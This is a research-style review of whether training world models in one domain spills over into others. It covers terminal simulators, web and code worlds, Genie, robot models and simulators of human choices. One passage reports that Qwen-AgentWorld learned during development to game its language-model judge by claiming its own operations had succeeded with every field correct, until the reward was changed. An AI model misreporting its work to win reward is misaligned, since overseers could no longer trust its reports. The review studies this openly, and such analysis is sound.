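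Some researchers design artificial tasks to produce this kind of spillover. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposed teaching models to reason on tasks with few symbols before they learn language. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained first on a small amount of data from simple algorithms could reach the same loss with only 55% of the usual text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on puzzles about invented people and facts. The models improved on every test of combining real facts, although training on real questions worked better still. Since the facts in the puzzles were fictional, the models must have learned something about how to combine information.

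### Where a narrow world model would fall

These results suggest looking at what changes between training cases and whether the model has to infer it. A simulator of one grid with a known layout leaves a model very little to infer. GridSFM trained on more than 50 layouts, but it receives each one as an input. ChemWorld is much closer to the automata because its laws are hidden and can change. So is a model of patients, because it has to infer a person's condition from an incomplete history.

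Engineers also have good reasons to add variety. A grid model trained on many layouts and equipment settings should work better on a new grid, and hiding some of those settings during training would prepare it for incomplete measurements. If the variety argument is right, these changes would also make the model's weights more useful elsewhere, even though its subject would be no broader.

### An experiment to separate subject from variety

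Lee and colleagues don't report training on a single fixed rule, and no one seems to have published a direct comparison between one rule and many. Such a comparison would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train identical networks on automata with 1, 100, 10,000 and 80,000 rules, keeping the number of tokens and the compressibility of the data the same. They would need to repeat the one-rule condition with several rules, because any single rule might be unusual. All the networks would then train on the same text, with well-chosen starting values. The amounts of text tested should include 100 million tokens, where Stern and colleagues still found a benefit.

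Suppose training on 80,000 rules reduces perplexity by 5%. If training on one rule reduces it by only 0.5%, most of the gain comes from variety, and a model of one fixed system should transfer little. If one rule reduces it by 4%, a fixed system can transfer almost as well, and developers can't rely on a lack of variety to prevent spillover.

With a fixed number of tokens, a network trained on fewer rules gets more training examples of each. The experiments on whole numbers had the same problem. A second series could hold the number of examples per rule constant and let the total vary. A third could compare 100 similar rules with 100 very different ones.

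The same design would work with power grids. One model would train on a single grid layout, another on thousands of layouts given as inputs, and a third on thousands of hidden layouts that it must infer from the power flows. The physics and data format would be the same for all three. If only the third model then learned language faster than a model without grid training, the likely cause would be having to infer many different layouts. If none did, the benefit of automata would probably depend on something that power flows lack. Grid developers would then have better evidence that publishing their models' weights adds little to language models.

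## Terminal simulators: training in one domain, gains in others

Lee and colleagues had to replace their networks' input and output layers before automaton training could help with text. A language model can learn to predict a computer terminal without such a change, because the commands and output are already text. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team presented Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model that predicts what a computer environment will return after an agent acts. In one experiment, the team trained a model to predict only terminal output, and it also got better at predicting the results of software-engineering tools, web searches and calls to other programs.

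### What the model predicts

Suppose an agent writes a file and, several steps later, runs a command that counts the file's bytes. The world model has no file to inspect, so it has to find the contents in the history and count them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which the model counted letter by letter, including the line breaks, and correctly predicted 53.

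Other predictions require knowledge of how programs interact. In another example, an agent requests data from a web server that never started because software the server needs is missing. The request returns nothing, so the program meant to format the data stops with a particular error message. To predict that message, a model must follow the whole chain of causes.

The full Qwen-AgentWorld covers seven domains: terminals, software-engineering tools, web search, tool calls, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Its tool calls use MCP, a standard way to connect language models to outside software. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the screen. Its first training stage used records of agents at work and texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. The second used about 7,000 examples with written-out reasoning,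 and the third was reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, a language model compares each prediction with the real output and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Small programs also check some predictions for specific facts. The team tests the finished models with the same five ratings, converted to a score out of 100.

A model trained this much in so many domains isn't narrow. The most relevant experiment for narrow models used only the last stage and one domain.

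### Training on terminals alone

Zuo and colleagues started with an internal version of Qwen3.5, a general language model with 35 billion parameters that had received general training but no world-model training. They trained it with reinforcement learning on terminal data and tested its predictions in four text domains every ten steps. The first two columns below show its scores after 100 steps. The other two show scores for the public Qwen3.5, which also had no world-model training, and the full Qwen-AgentWorld of the same size.

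| Domain | Before | After terminal training | Public Qwen3.5 | Full Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 65.6 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 64.8 |

The score rose by 14.2 points for terminals, the training domain, and by 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for tool calls. The average gain in the other three domains was about two-thirds of the gain for terminals. In software engineering, the model came within about two points of the full Qwen-AgentWorld. The gains appeared within the first ten steps and lasted.

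Zuo and colleagues conclude that the training reinforced general knowledge about how environments respond to actions, how errors spread and how changes add up over many turns. Part of the gain looks less impressive next to the public model. If the test questions were the same, terminal training only brought the internal version up to the level on terminals and tool calls that the public model had reached through ordinary training. But the internal version's scores for software engineering and search ended well above the public model's, so ordinary training doesn't explain all of the spillover.

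The experiment included no copy of the model trained for 100 steps on a different domain, so it can't show whether terminals are an unusually good training domain. It also tested only predictions of computer environments, so it can't show whether the model improved at mathematics or writing.

### Agents that practise inside a simulator

Better prediction doesn't necessarily make agents better. Zuo and colleagues tested separately whether it does, by having other models practise in an environment simulated by the largest Qwen-AgentWorld, which has 397 billion parameters.

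One test used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that do everyday digital work such as scheduling and sorting email. The simulator had never trained on OpenClaw. The team used a small number of real sessions to generate 4,000 simulated ones with different starting conditions and goals. A second agent practised on simulations by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model not trained as a simulator.

| Simulator used for practice | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
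|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Because the result with Qwen3.6-Plus was weak, extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain, and the quality of the simulator evidently mattered.

A good simulator wasn't always enough. On MCPMark, a set of 127 tool-use tasks, practice in Qwen-AgentWorld raised an agent's success rate only from 21.5% to 24.6%. On another benchmark, Tool Decathlon, the rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each session, such as which errors to produce, what information to withhold and what the final state should be, and the success rates reached 33.8% on MCPMark and 36.1% on Tool Decathlon. The instructions came from tasks that stronger agents had solved in real environments, so part of the benefit may come from those agents' work. The MCPMark gain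 of 12.3 percentage points also amounts to only about 16 more tasks, and its 95% margin of error is roughly 11 points.

To train search agents, the team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, because an agent can't answer questions about an invented world from memory and has to search. In one, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator produces matching news articles and population records. After 60 training steps in such worlds, an agent's score for collecting facts from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator was better for training partly because it was less helpful than a real search engine, with instructions to leave full answers out of its search results. Its agent learned to open more pages, from 2.5 per task to 4.0, while the other agent's count fell to 1.5.

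Two other studies found simulated practice useful. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict what happens in five text environments. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, an agent that learned from 1,000 simulated successes did as well as one that learned from 1,000 real ones. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on more than a million browsing sessions. Training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 simulated sessions raised its success rate on the web tasks in WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7%. The paper warns that the simulator tends to overestimate how well an agent's actions will turn out, which could teach the agent bad habits.

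In all these experiments, the agents practised the same kind of task they were tested on. The results show that a learned simulator can replace a real environment, and sometimes improve on it, but not that practice in one domain makes an agent better in another. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of transfer, and most of their agents got worse at unfamiliar tasks.

### A predictor that became a better agent

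For their third result, Zuo and colleagues used no separate simulator. They trained the internal Qwen3.5 to predict environments, then tested the same weights as an agent without further training. During the prediction training, the model only read a history and an action and predicted the environment's response. It never called a tool or carried out a task.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
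| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts online) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (function calls) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The team counts the last three benchmarks as outside the training domains. That seems right for the two OpenClaw benchmarks but generous for BFCL, since the MCP data also consists largely of tool calls.

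Judging from the agents' written reasoning, a plausible explanation for the gains is that the training made them better at predicting what their actions would do. When agents predicted the result of a step on Terminal-Bench before taking it, they were right 69.9% of the time without the training and 78.3% with it. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. The original model assumed that the server would apply its routing settings before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the wrong settings until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the check came first and fixed the list of recipients.

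The experiment has no control model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. The public Qwen3.5 scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, so prediction training brought the internal version to about the level already reached with ordinary training. Any good course of reinforcement learning might therefore have produced much of the gain on these two benchmarks. Two other studies give some independent support for a benefit specific to prediction. Shrivastava and colleagues, cited by Zuo and colleagues, made an agent predict terminal output during its normal training and roughly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Li and colleagues found that agents in simulated households and laboratories reached higher success rates if they learned to predict the environment before they learned to act. In both studies, though, the benefit was in the domain used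 for training.

Some people favour world models because predictors don't act, and this result should worry them. If a team builds its predictor by fine-tuning a language model, the same weights can be used as an agent, and the training may have made that agent better. A separate network trained only on voltages or blood tests doesn't have this problem.

### Why terminal training might help elsewhere

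The terminal experiment started from a general language model, which had already learned a lot before it trained on terminals. The public 35-billion-parameter Qwen-AgentWorld also started from one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, according to Qwen's description. Qwen calls it a "native" world model because predicting environments was a goal from continued pretraining onwards. Ten steps of reinforcement learning on terminals can hardly have taught the experiment's model how search engines work. More likely, they taught it to use what it had learned before when asked to act as a simulator. A network trained from random weights on terminals alone would have had no knowledge of search to draw on.

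The shared text format also helped, since the model could apply anything it learned about terminals to the other domains without new layers. But text alone doesn't produce transfer. Liu and colleagues' environments all use text, and similar wording was not the main factor in how well their agents performed in other environments. Training on the box-pushing puzzle harmed their model's performance on laboratory tasks less than training on household chores did, even though the chores use commands similar to the laboratory ones.

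The results may differ because those agents were learning which actions to choose, while the terminal model was learning what actions lead to. A habit such as opening every cupboard helps in a household but not in an online shop, whereas a failed command usually leaves everything as it was in many environments.

The scoring could have exaggerated the transfer. A language model supplied most of the reward and also graded the tests, so the trained model could have learned a style that such judges score highly in every domain. This concern is realistic because during development the model learned to praise its own output, for example by stating that an operation had succeeded with every field correct. The team changed the reward to discourage this. It also compared three different judges, which ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. This agreement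 makes the choice of judge less important, but all three could share a bias.

Checks by small programs offer a partial test, though they cover the full Qwen-AgentWorld and not the version trained only on terminals. The 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 54.5% on terminals, up from 36.8% for the public Qwen3.5, and 48.7% on software engineering, up from 28.5%. The gains were much smaller on search (40.7% to 44.9%) and tool calls (57.8% to 60.5%). At the larger size, accuracy on search fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. The improvement in software engineering looks real, but the judge may have scored search too high. The checks aren't fully independent, since the team also used a language model to catch wrong answers that the programs had accepted.

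The explanation most relevant to narrow models is that a terminal is a broad domain. Its inputs are a small set of keystrokes, but with them a user can run Python, search a database, install software or download a web page. Many software-engineering tools run terminal commands directly, so some of the gain in software engineering comes from overlap between the two domains. A power-grid model, by contrast, usually has many possible settings but covers only one kind of system.

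### Transfer between web pages, games and code

The WebWorld study used the same basic approach as the terminal experiment but tested transfer by fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues trained both their web simulator and an ordinary Qwen3 model on a small number of examples from other environments. The scores below combine a judge's ratings of accuracy and realism, out of a maximum of 1.

| New environment | Qwen3 with 3,000 examples | Web simulator with 1,500 examples |
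|---|---|---|
| Online services (APIs) | 0.258 | 0.299 |
| Code | 0.196 | 0.396 |
| Games | 0.374 | 0.473 |
| Desktop computers | 0.511 | 0.705 |

Using half as many examples, the web simulator did better than the ordinary Qwen3 in every environment. By Hernandez and colleagues' measure, the web training was equivalent to more than 1,500 examples from each new environment. But Xiao and colleagues had also mixed ordinary conversation and general prediction tasks into the web data. The web simulator had learned the answer format from a million earlier predictions, while the ordinary Qwen3 had to learn it from the new examples. Xiao and colleagues attribute other open models' low scores on their web benchmark to mismatched output formats. The table therefore can't separate the effect of learning how environments work from the effect of learning how to write a prediction.

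Li and colleagues trained one model on several environments at once and compared it with models trained on each separately. Every environment contributed 1,000 sessions in both cases, so any improvement had to come from the other environments' data or from the additional training. Combining household, laboratory and text-adventure data made learning faster and the final predictions more accurate. Adding an online shop also helped, and the shop and the text adventures gained the most. The separately trained model predicted better only on StableToolBench, a collection of single requests to online tools. These requests have no earlier actions to keep track of, so StableToolBench has the least in common with the other environments.

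The same study shows where a text simulator becomes unreliable. Li and colleagues let agents complete tasks in the simulator, then repeated the agents' actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of those repeated actions by the agents' usual success rate in the real environment. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average ratio was above 0.9 in the household, laboratory and text-adventure environments but only 0.67 in the shop, because the simulator couldn't predict the shop's varied search results. For one agent, starting the simulation with real search results raised the ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent may have more to learn in open-ended domains, but it is also more likely to learn false things from a simulator of them.

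### Families of code worlds

The strongest test of what transfers is a September 2026 study by Schwoebel and colleagues. It used worlds defined by code, so the right answer to every problem is certain. In the List Functions benchmark, each world is a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. If the rule is to reverse the list, then 3, 1, 4 becomes 4, 1, 3. The model gets a few examples and has to apply the rule to a new list.

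Schwoebel and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 128 of these rules and tested it on 60 others. It solved 40% of the new problems (95% confidence interval 35% to 45%). A control model trained on the same problems with wrong answers solved only 6%. The original model scored zero, but only because it added explanations when the test required a bare list. The control model had also learned the right format, so the gap of 34 percentage points between the two trained models shows that the first had got better at working out unfamiliar rules.

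Training on more rules raised accuracy on new rules from 29% with 16 rules to 49% with 64, but accuracy levelled off beyond that. Each figure comes from a single training run. The pattern resembles the case for variety in cellular automata, but here the transfer stayed within one family of problems.

When Schwoebel and colleagues trained a model on 21 classic algorithms, such as ways to sort a list or search a network, it got no better at eight others. They describe this as weak evidence, because the original model could solve almost none of the eight and might have failed at them however much it had learned. More surprisingly, training on solutions to a problem in four programming languages did not clearly help models solve the same problem in a fifth. A strong coding model's success rate went from 28% to 30%, well within the margin of error, and a weaker one's fell from 29% to 27%.

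Training on solutions in one programming language, Python or Java, did not help with the other, at least in 60 short training steps, even though a programmer would say that solutions to the same problem in the two languages have a great deal in common. It is therefore risky to judge from subject matter alone whether two domains are close enough for transfer.

These findings are compatible with the terminal result. Predicting a terminal and predicting a software tool both require a model to keep track of files, work out what a program will do and recognise when it will fail. Sorting a list and matching pieces of text have fewer steps in common. The two studies also used different training methods. One used reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and the other used a short course of worked examples. Only Schwoebel and colleagues ran a control to test whether the correct answers mattered.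 The terminal team could run a similar control by rewarding the model for matching the output of a randomly chosen command. If its search predictions still improved, little of that improvement would come from what it had learned about terminals.

### Conditions that favour spillover

Spillover seems most likely when a developer fine-tunes a general language model on varied problems that require the same steps as the target task. The general model supplies knowledge of the target, and training on accurate outcomes teaches it to apply that knowledge. Training in a simulator also helps more if the model is still poor at those steps, which may be why the fictional search worlds raised the smaller agent's score by 16 points and the larger one's by only 4.

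A numerical grid model such as GridSFM meets few of these conditions, but a developer could meet more of them while still modeling only power grids. For example, a language model could operate a grid simulator by typing a command to disconnect a line, then reading a table of the new flows. Training it to predict those tables would have much in common with terminal training. The model would have to remember which lines were out of service, work out the effect of the next command and anticipate errors, and it could use those skills with other software.

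To test whether the subject or the interface matters more, researchers could train one copy of the public Qwen3.5 to predict a real terminal and another to predict the grid simulator through typed commands, for the same number of steps. Programs would then score both copies on software engineering, search and some tasks that involve no simulation. If only the terminal copy improved, the likely reason would be the variety of software behind the terminal, and a grid simulator with a text interface would be fairly safe to share. If both improved by the same amount, restricting training to a narrow subject would offer little protection when the model being trained is a general language model.

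## Broad physical and social simulators

Broad simulators are the natural comparison for narrow world models. They aim to cover the physical world or human behaviour in general, much as Qwen-AgentWorld covers many kinds of software. Some generate scenes that a person or robot can move through, and others predict what people will choose or say.

### Explorable worlds learned from video

Google DeepMind's Genie models turn a text description or an image into a scene that a user can explore. Genie 3, from August 2025, produces 24 frames per second and uses up to a minute of earlier frames, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. If a user turns away from a red door and then back, the model can use those earlier frames to put the door in the same place.

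In a video game, engineers write the rules for gravity, collisions and light. Genie 3 has no such rules and relies on regularities it learned from video, as Tran (2026) explains in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Most video isn't labelled with the actions behind it, so Genie 3 infers them from the changes between frames and builds its own vocabulary of actions. It can therefore learn from far more video than a model that needs labelled actions.

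Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models among the model's features. Only selected testers could use it at launch (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Its worlds stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3's, according to a Chinese news report (喻琰, 2026, *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*). The Decoder had quoted "multiple minutes" for Genie 3, so the two figures probably reflect different standards. Objects in Genie 4's scenes still drift as a simulation gets longer.

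### General agents in generated worlds

One of Genie's main aims is to help train general agents, which would count as spillover if a grid simulator did it. When Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2, it said that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back general embodied agents, and that Genie 2 could supply a limitless series of new ones.

The best-documented agent in this line is SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), a small Gemini model that receives video frames and instructions and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. The team trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, mostly on recordings of people playing. They then tested it in games it had never encountered, including a Viking survival game, and in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that in the Genie worlds it could find its way around, understand instructions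 and take sensible steps towards goals.

SIMA 2 could also improve by practising in a Genie world. One Gemini model set tasks, the agent attempted them, and another model scored the attempts, which became new training data. A generated world can therefore replace a hand-built one for at least some training. But the team assessed the Genie worlds by observation, without success rates. Improvement inside such a world also isn't evidence of improvement outside it.

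Training on games did not make SIMA 2 a better reasoner either, though it did transfer to other virtual worlds, which use the same screen, keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team reports that the agent kept Gemini's core reasoning abilities, and that this depended on mixing ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay.

Developers can also build a narrow simulator on top of a very general one. Waymo, the driverless-car company, built its driving simulator on Genie 3 and uses the simulator to create rare situations such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026).

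### From predicted video to robot movements

A world-action model predicts a short video of what should happen next, together with the robot movements that would produce it. In *OpenWAM* (September 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues built one from a 5-billion-parameter video generator and a new 1-billion-parameter network for movements. The video generator already contained a good deal of knowledge about how scenes change.

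If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, the model starts with the current camera image and random noise in place of the future frames and the movements. In each of ten steps, it removes some noise from both, and the two networks exchange intermediate results at every layer. The robot then carries out the finished movements, takes a new image and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the robot's movements depend on the predicted video by blocking the exchange of information between the video and movement networks. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of about 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the success rate was 87.4% with no exchange, 87.6% when only the video network could read from the movement network, and 92.4% when only the movement network could read from the video network. So what the video network computed about the future helped the robot act.

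V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learned by predicting a compressed description of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. Tran reports that it then needed only 62 hours of robot data to plan movements with new objects in new settings. This is transfer through weights from general video to robotics, and it matters because robot data is scarce.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, are also a good starting point for robot models. Across OpenWAM's eight simulated benchmarks, robot models that start from them did about as well overall as world-action models, which start from video prediction.

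### Mixing robots and human video

Roboticists had found transfer between different machines before world-action models became common. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recorded attempts from 22 types of robot. Its smaller model, RT-1-X, succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots. When a laboratory had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than a model trained on that laboratory's robot alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooled data.

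The project also tested one robot on skills that appeared only in other robots' data. The larger model succeeded 27% of the time without the pooled data and 76% with it. When the researchers removed the data from the robot that had demonstrated those skills, success fell to 43%. This drop makes it fairly clear that skills transferred from one robot to the other. Both were robot arms handling household objects, so the transfer was between similar machines and tasks.

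OpenWAM adds a comparison that holds the amount of extra pretraining data fixed. Wang and colleagues gave three copies of their model 600 hours each. One copy got only robot recordings. The other two got 250 hours of these and 350 hours of first-person video of people handling objects; one saw the two types in sequence and the other saw them mixed together. A fourth copy got no extra pretraining. All four then trained on the same RoboTwin tasks in tidy scenes.

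In tidy scenes, the extra pretraining helped modestly, and the robot-only copy did best. In scenes with random changes, which none of the copies had trained on, all three gained much more, and the two with human video did best. Greater variety therefore improved transfer but slightly reduced performance in familiar conditions. The human video contained no robot commands, so the model could only have learned about scenes and movement from it. But the robot-only data already covered many machines, so the experiment compares broad training data with even broader data, and every test used the same family of tasks.

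The finished OpenWAM model, trained on about 6,400 hours of data, averaged 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a test that alters familiar tasks for a single robot arm. The best model averaged 89.0%. When the camera moved, OpenWAM's success rate was only 33.8%. Wang and colleagues blame these weak results on the model's small, uniform collection of single-arm data and its reliance on predicting fine visual detail. They conclude that an embodied model generalises well when its pretraining includes data close to the test conditions. If they are right, much of a broad simulator's advantage comes from having trained on similar cases rather than from having learned general laws of physics.

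### Convincing videos that a robot can't follow

A stricter test is whether a robot can carry out the future that a video model predicts for a task it has never practised. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) tested prediction and movement separately. They trained a network on 9,637 hours of robot data to infer which movement connects two images, then froze it. They gave the frozen network either a recording of a robot doing the task or a video model's prediction, and had a simulated robot carry out the inferred movements.

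| Source of the movements | LIBERO tasks | RoboTwin tasks (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded movements, replayed | 72.3% | 66.7% |
| Inferred from recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| Inferred from Cosmos's predictions | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Inferred from Wan2.2's predictions | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos with an added training goal | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Wan2.2 with an added training goal | 47.0% | 59.6% |

Cosmos and Wan2.2 are broad video models from Nvidia and Alibaba. The frozen network succeeded with recorded video, so the problem was in the predictions. Much of their detail was in the background, while the robot's gripper looked flat and its fingers were in impossible positions. A viewer might not notice if the gripper were two centimetres out of place, but that error would make the robot miss the cup.

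The added training goal corrects this. During training, the frozen network infers movements from the predicted images, and the video model is penalized if they differ from the correct ones, so it learns to predict the gripper accurately. The frozen network was used in both the training and part of the test, which could exaggerate the improvement. But the same training also helped robots that choose movements without that network. For example, it raised one world-action model's success on LIBERO-Plus from 35.1% to 47.2%.

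Two very broad video models failed almost completely on new tasks until a much more specialised model, trained only to infer robot movements, supplied information about which details mattered. This is evidence against a simple split in which broad models transfer and narrow ones don't, and it shows that work on a narrow problem can improve broad models.

Other tests point to the same weakness. Tran describes research on video generators that found visual realism and physical accuracy to be essentially unrelated. Tran also describes an analysis of driving and robotics models in which cars swerved for no reason and objects passed through barriers. An agent trained in such a simulation may learn to ignore barriers.

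### A single game that improved a general video model

In *OnlineWM*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrow training improves broader ability, the direction of transfer that matters most for narrow models. They further trained HY-World 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates explorable worlds, in a single game, Minecraft. The original model often failed to follow unusual commands, such as looking up while walking, because such combinations were rare in its training data.

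OnlineWM runs 32 copies of the game in parallel. In each copy, it tries eight actions from the same moment, measures how badly the model predicts each outcome, and trains on cases that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also contrasts two outcomes from the same starting point. If looking up and looking left start from the same image, the model can tell the results apart only by using the command.

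On difficult Minecraft scenes, the share of commands the model followed correctly rose from 24.0% to 42.5%. Training on randomly chosen Minecraft actions had already raised it to 35.6%, so more than half of the gain came from the game data alone.

Miao and colleagues then gave the model ordinary images from outside the game, with no further training. In the examples they present, it followed camera commands more accurately than the version without Minecraft training. This is spillover from a single game to general scenes. However, they show only selected scenes, give no overall score, and didn't test a copy trained for equally long on other footage with fast camera movements. The model could also already depict general scenes before the Minecraft training. It seems to have learned from the game how to follow a set of camera commands that work the same way everywhere, much as terminal training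 seems to have helped a language model use knowledge it already had.

### Models that predict human choices

Social simulators learn from records of what people do. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They gathered 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. A transcript might describe two slot machines, then list which one the participant chose each time and what it paid.

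Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments that tested both. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's story, added a third option or switched to logical reasoning problems, which were not in its training data.

Binz and colleagues also tested general ability before and after fine-tuning, which would be useful to do for grid and patient models. Centaur scored about the same as the original Llama on a condensed set of standard benchmarks, except that it improved on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. So learning to predict human choices across much of experimental psychology produced no clear general gain. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, so heavier training could have a larger effect in either direction.

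Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still gave answers that fitted the original task. Centaur may therefore rely partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts. That would resemble the shortcuts in Vafa and colleagues' orbit model and make transfer to real conversations less likely.

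### Simulated individuals

In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to simulate 1,052 real Americans. They gave the model a transcript of an interview of about two hours with each person and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. Its answers to a large social survey matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

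Simulations based only on demographic details reached 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added a lot. But the interviews didn't clearly help in economic games, which are closer to negotiation than surveys are. In these games, participants decide how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger.

Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues later found weaker results in 19 preregistered studies, run in 2025 with simulated people based on detailed survey data. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but simulations based on simple demographic profiles were just as accurate. The correlation between simulated and real answers was only about 0.2, although adding personal detail improved it. A simulation can score well by giving the answer most people would give, without capturing how individuals differ. The simulations were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes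 and moderate politics, so an organisation that relied on them could misjudge everyone else.

### From predicting people to influencing them

A model that predicts how people will react to a message can help someone choose what to say. In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. In one method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of several possible replies would be, and the system sent the highest-rated one. Additional training of this sort made the models up to 51% more persuasive.

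Tailoring arguments to the individual participant helped much less, adding under one percentage point on average. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a stronger effect in short debates involving 900 people. When GPT-4 had its human opponent's age, politics and other personal details, it was more persuasive than the opponent in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without those details, it did about as well as a human did. The studies differed in their topics, models and comparison groups, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

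Evidence on negotiation comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, learned from records of human games to predict what other players would do, and used the predictions to plan its moves and messages. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. But Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied further games in 2024 and found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and was still worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

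Training a model to predict what persuades people can therefore improve persuasion, and training it to predict how people play a negotiation game can help in that game. Neither result shows that a general predictor such as Centaur would make an agent more persuasive. A direct test would train one copy of a language model as Centaur was trained and another for just as long on other text, then have both negotiate with people over the same sums of money.

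### What broad simulators could be used for

Stanford HAI's brief and Tran's primer, both from July 2026, predict large benefits from physical simulators. Stanford HAI's examples are a hospital trying out a new emergency department and an aerospace company testing a wing before it builds a prototype. Smaller organisations could afford such tests if they no longer had to commission a simulator for every problem. Tran adds that surgical robots could train on generated video, because real footage is scarce. The brief discloses that Fei-Fei Li, one of its authors, runs the world-model company World Labs. According to 喻琰, the chip-maker AMD announced in September 2026 that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion.

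Stanford HAI and Tran both worry about the same breadth. Stanford HAI points out that a model that guides aid through a disaster zone could also guide a weapon. Tran describes how a drone with a good internal picture of its surroundings could keep flying when an enemy jams its satellite navigation. She also argues that a general simulator could help less capable states develop advanced weapons with fewer physical tests. The drone example is more convincing for now, because weapons designers need accurate physics, and the video models that Zhao and colleagues tested couldn't reliably place a gripper. Tran herself expects physical validation to remain necessary.

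Her third example, attacks on industrial equipment, is in-domain misuse, as with the grid and toxicity models, so it doesn't depend on a model's breadth. She thinks the hard part of such an attack is understanding the target well enough to cause a particular physical effect. A model trained on data from one type of chemical plant might help with that more than Genie would.

Both documents also describe the risk of simulator errors. Stanford HAI explains that if a simulator understates how easily a car skids in the rain, a car trained in it may drive too fast, and a test in the same simulator will miss the problem. An attacker could also plant such errors. Tran cites an experiment in which researchers altered the inputs of a driving simulator while its videos still looked normal. Training on the corrupted videos made a driving system's planning about 20% worse. With a broad simulator, one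 flaw could affect every robot, car and drone trained in it.

### Why the comparison remains uneven

None of the experiments described here used the same test to measure spillover from a narrow simulator and a broad one. Researchers tested grid models on other grids, OpenWAM on robot tasks and Centaur on general benchmarks. SIMA 2's success in new virtual worlds can't be compared with GENCO's failure on new grids, because neither was tested in the other's setting.

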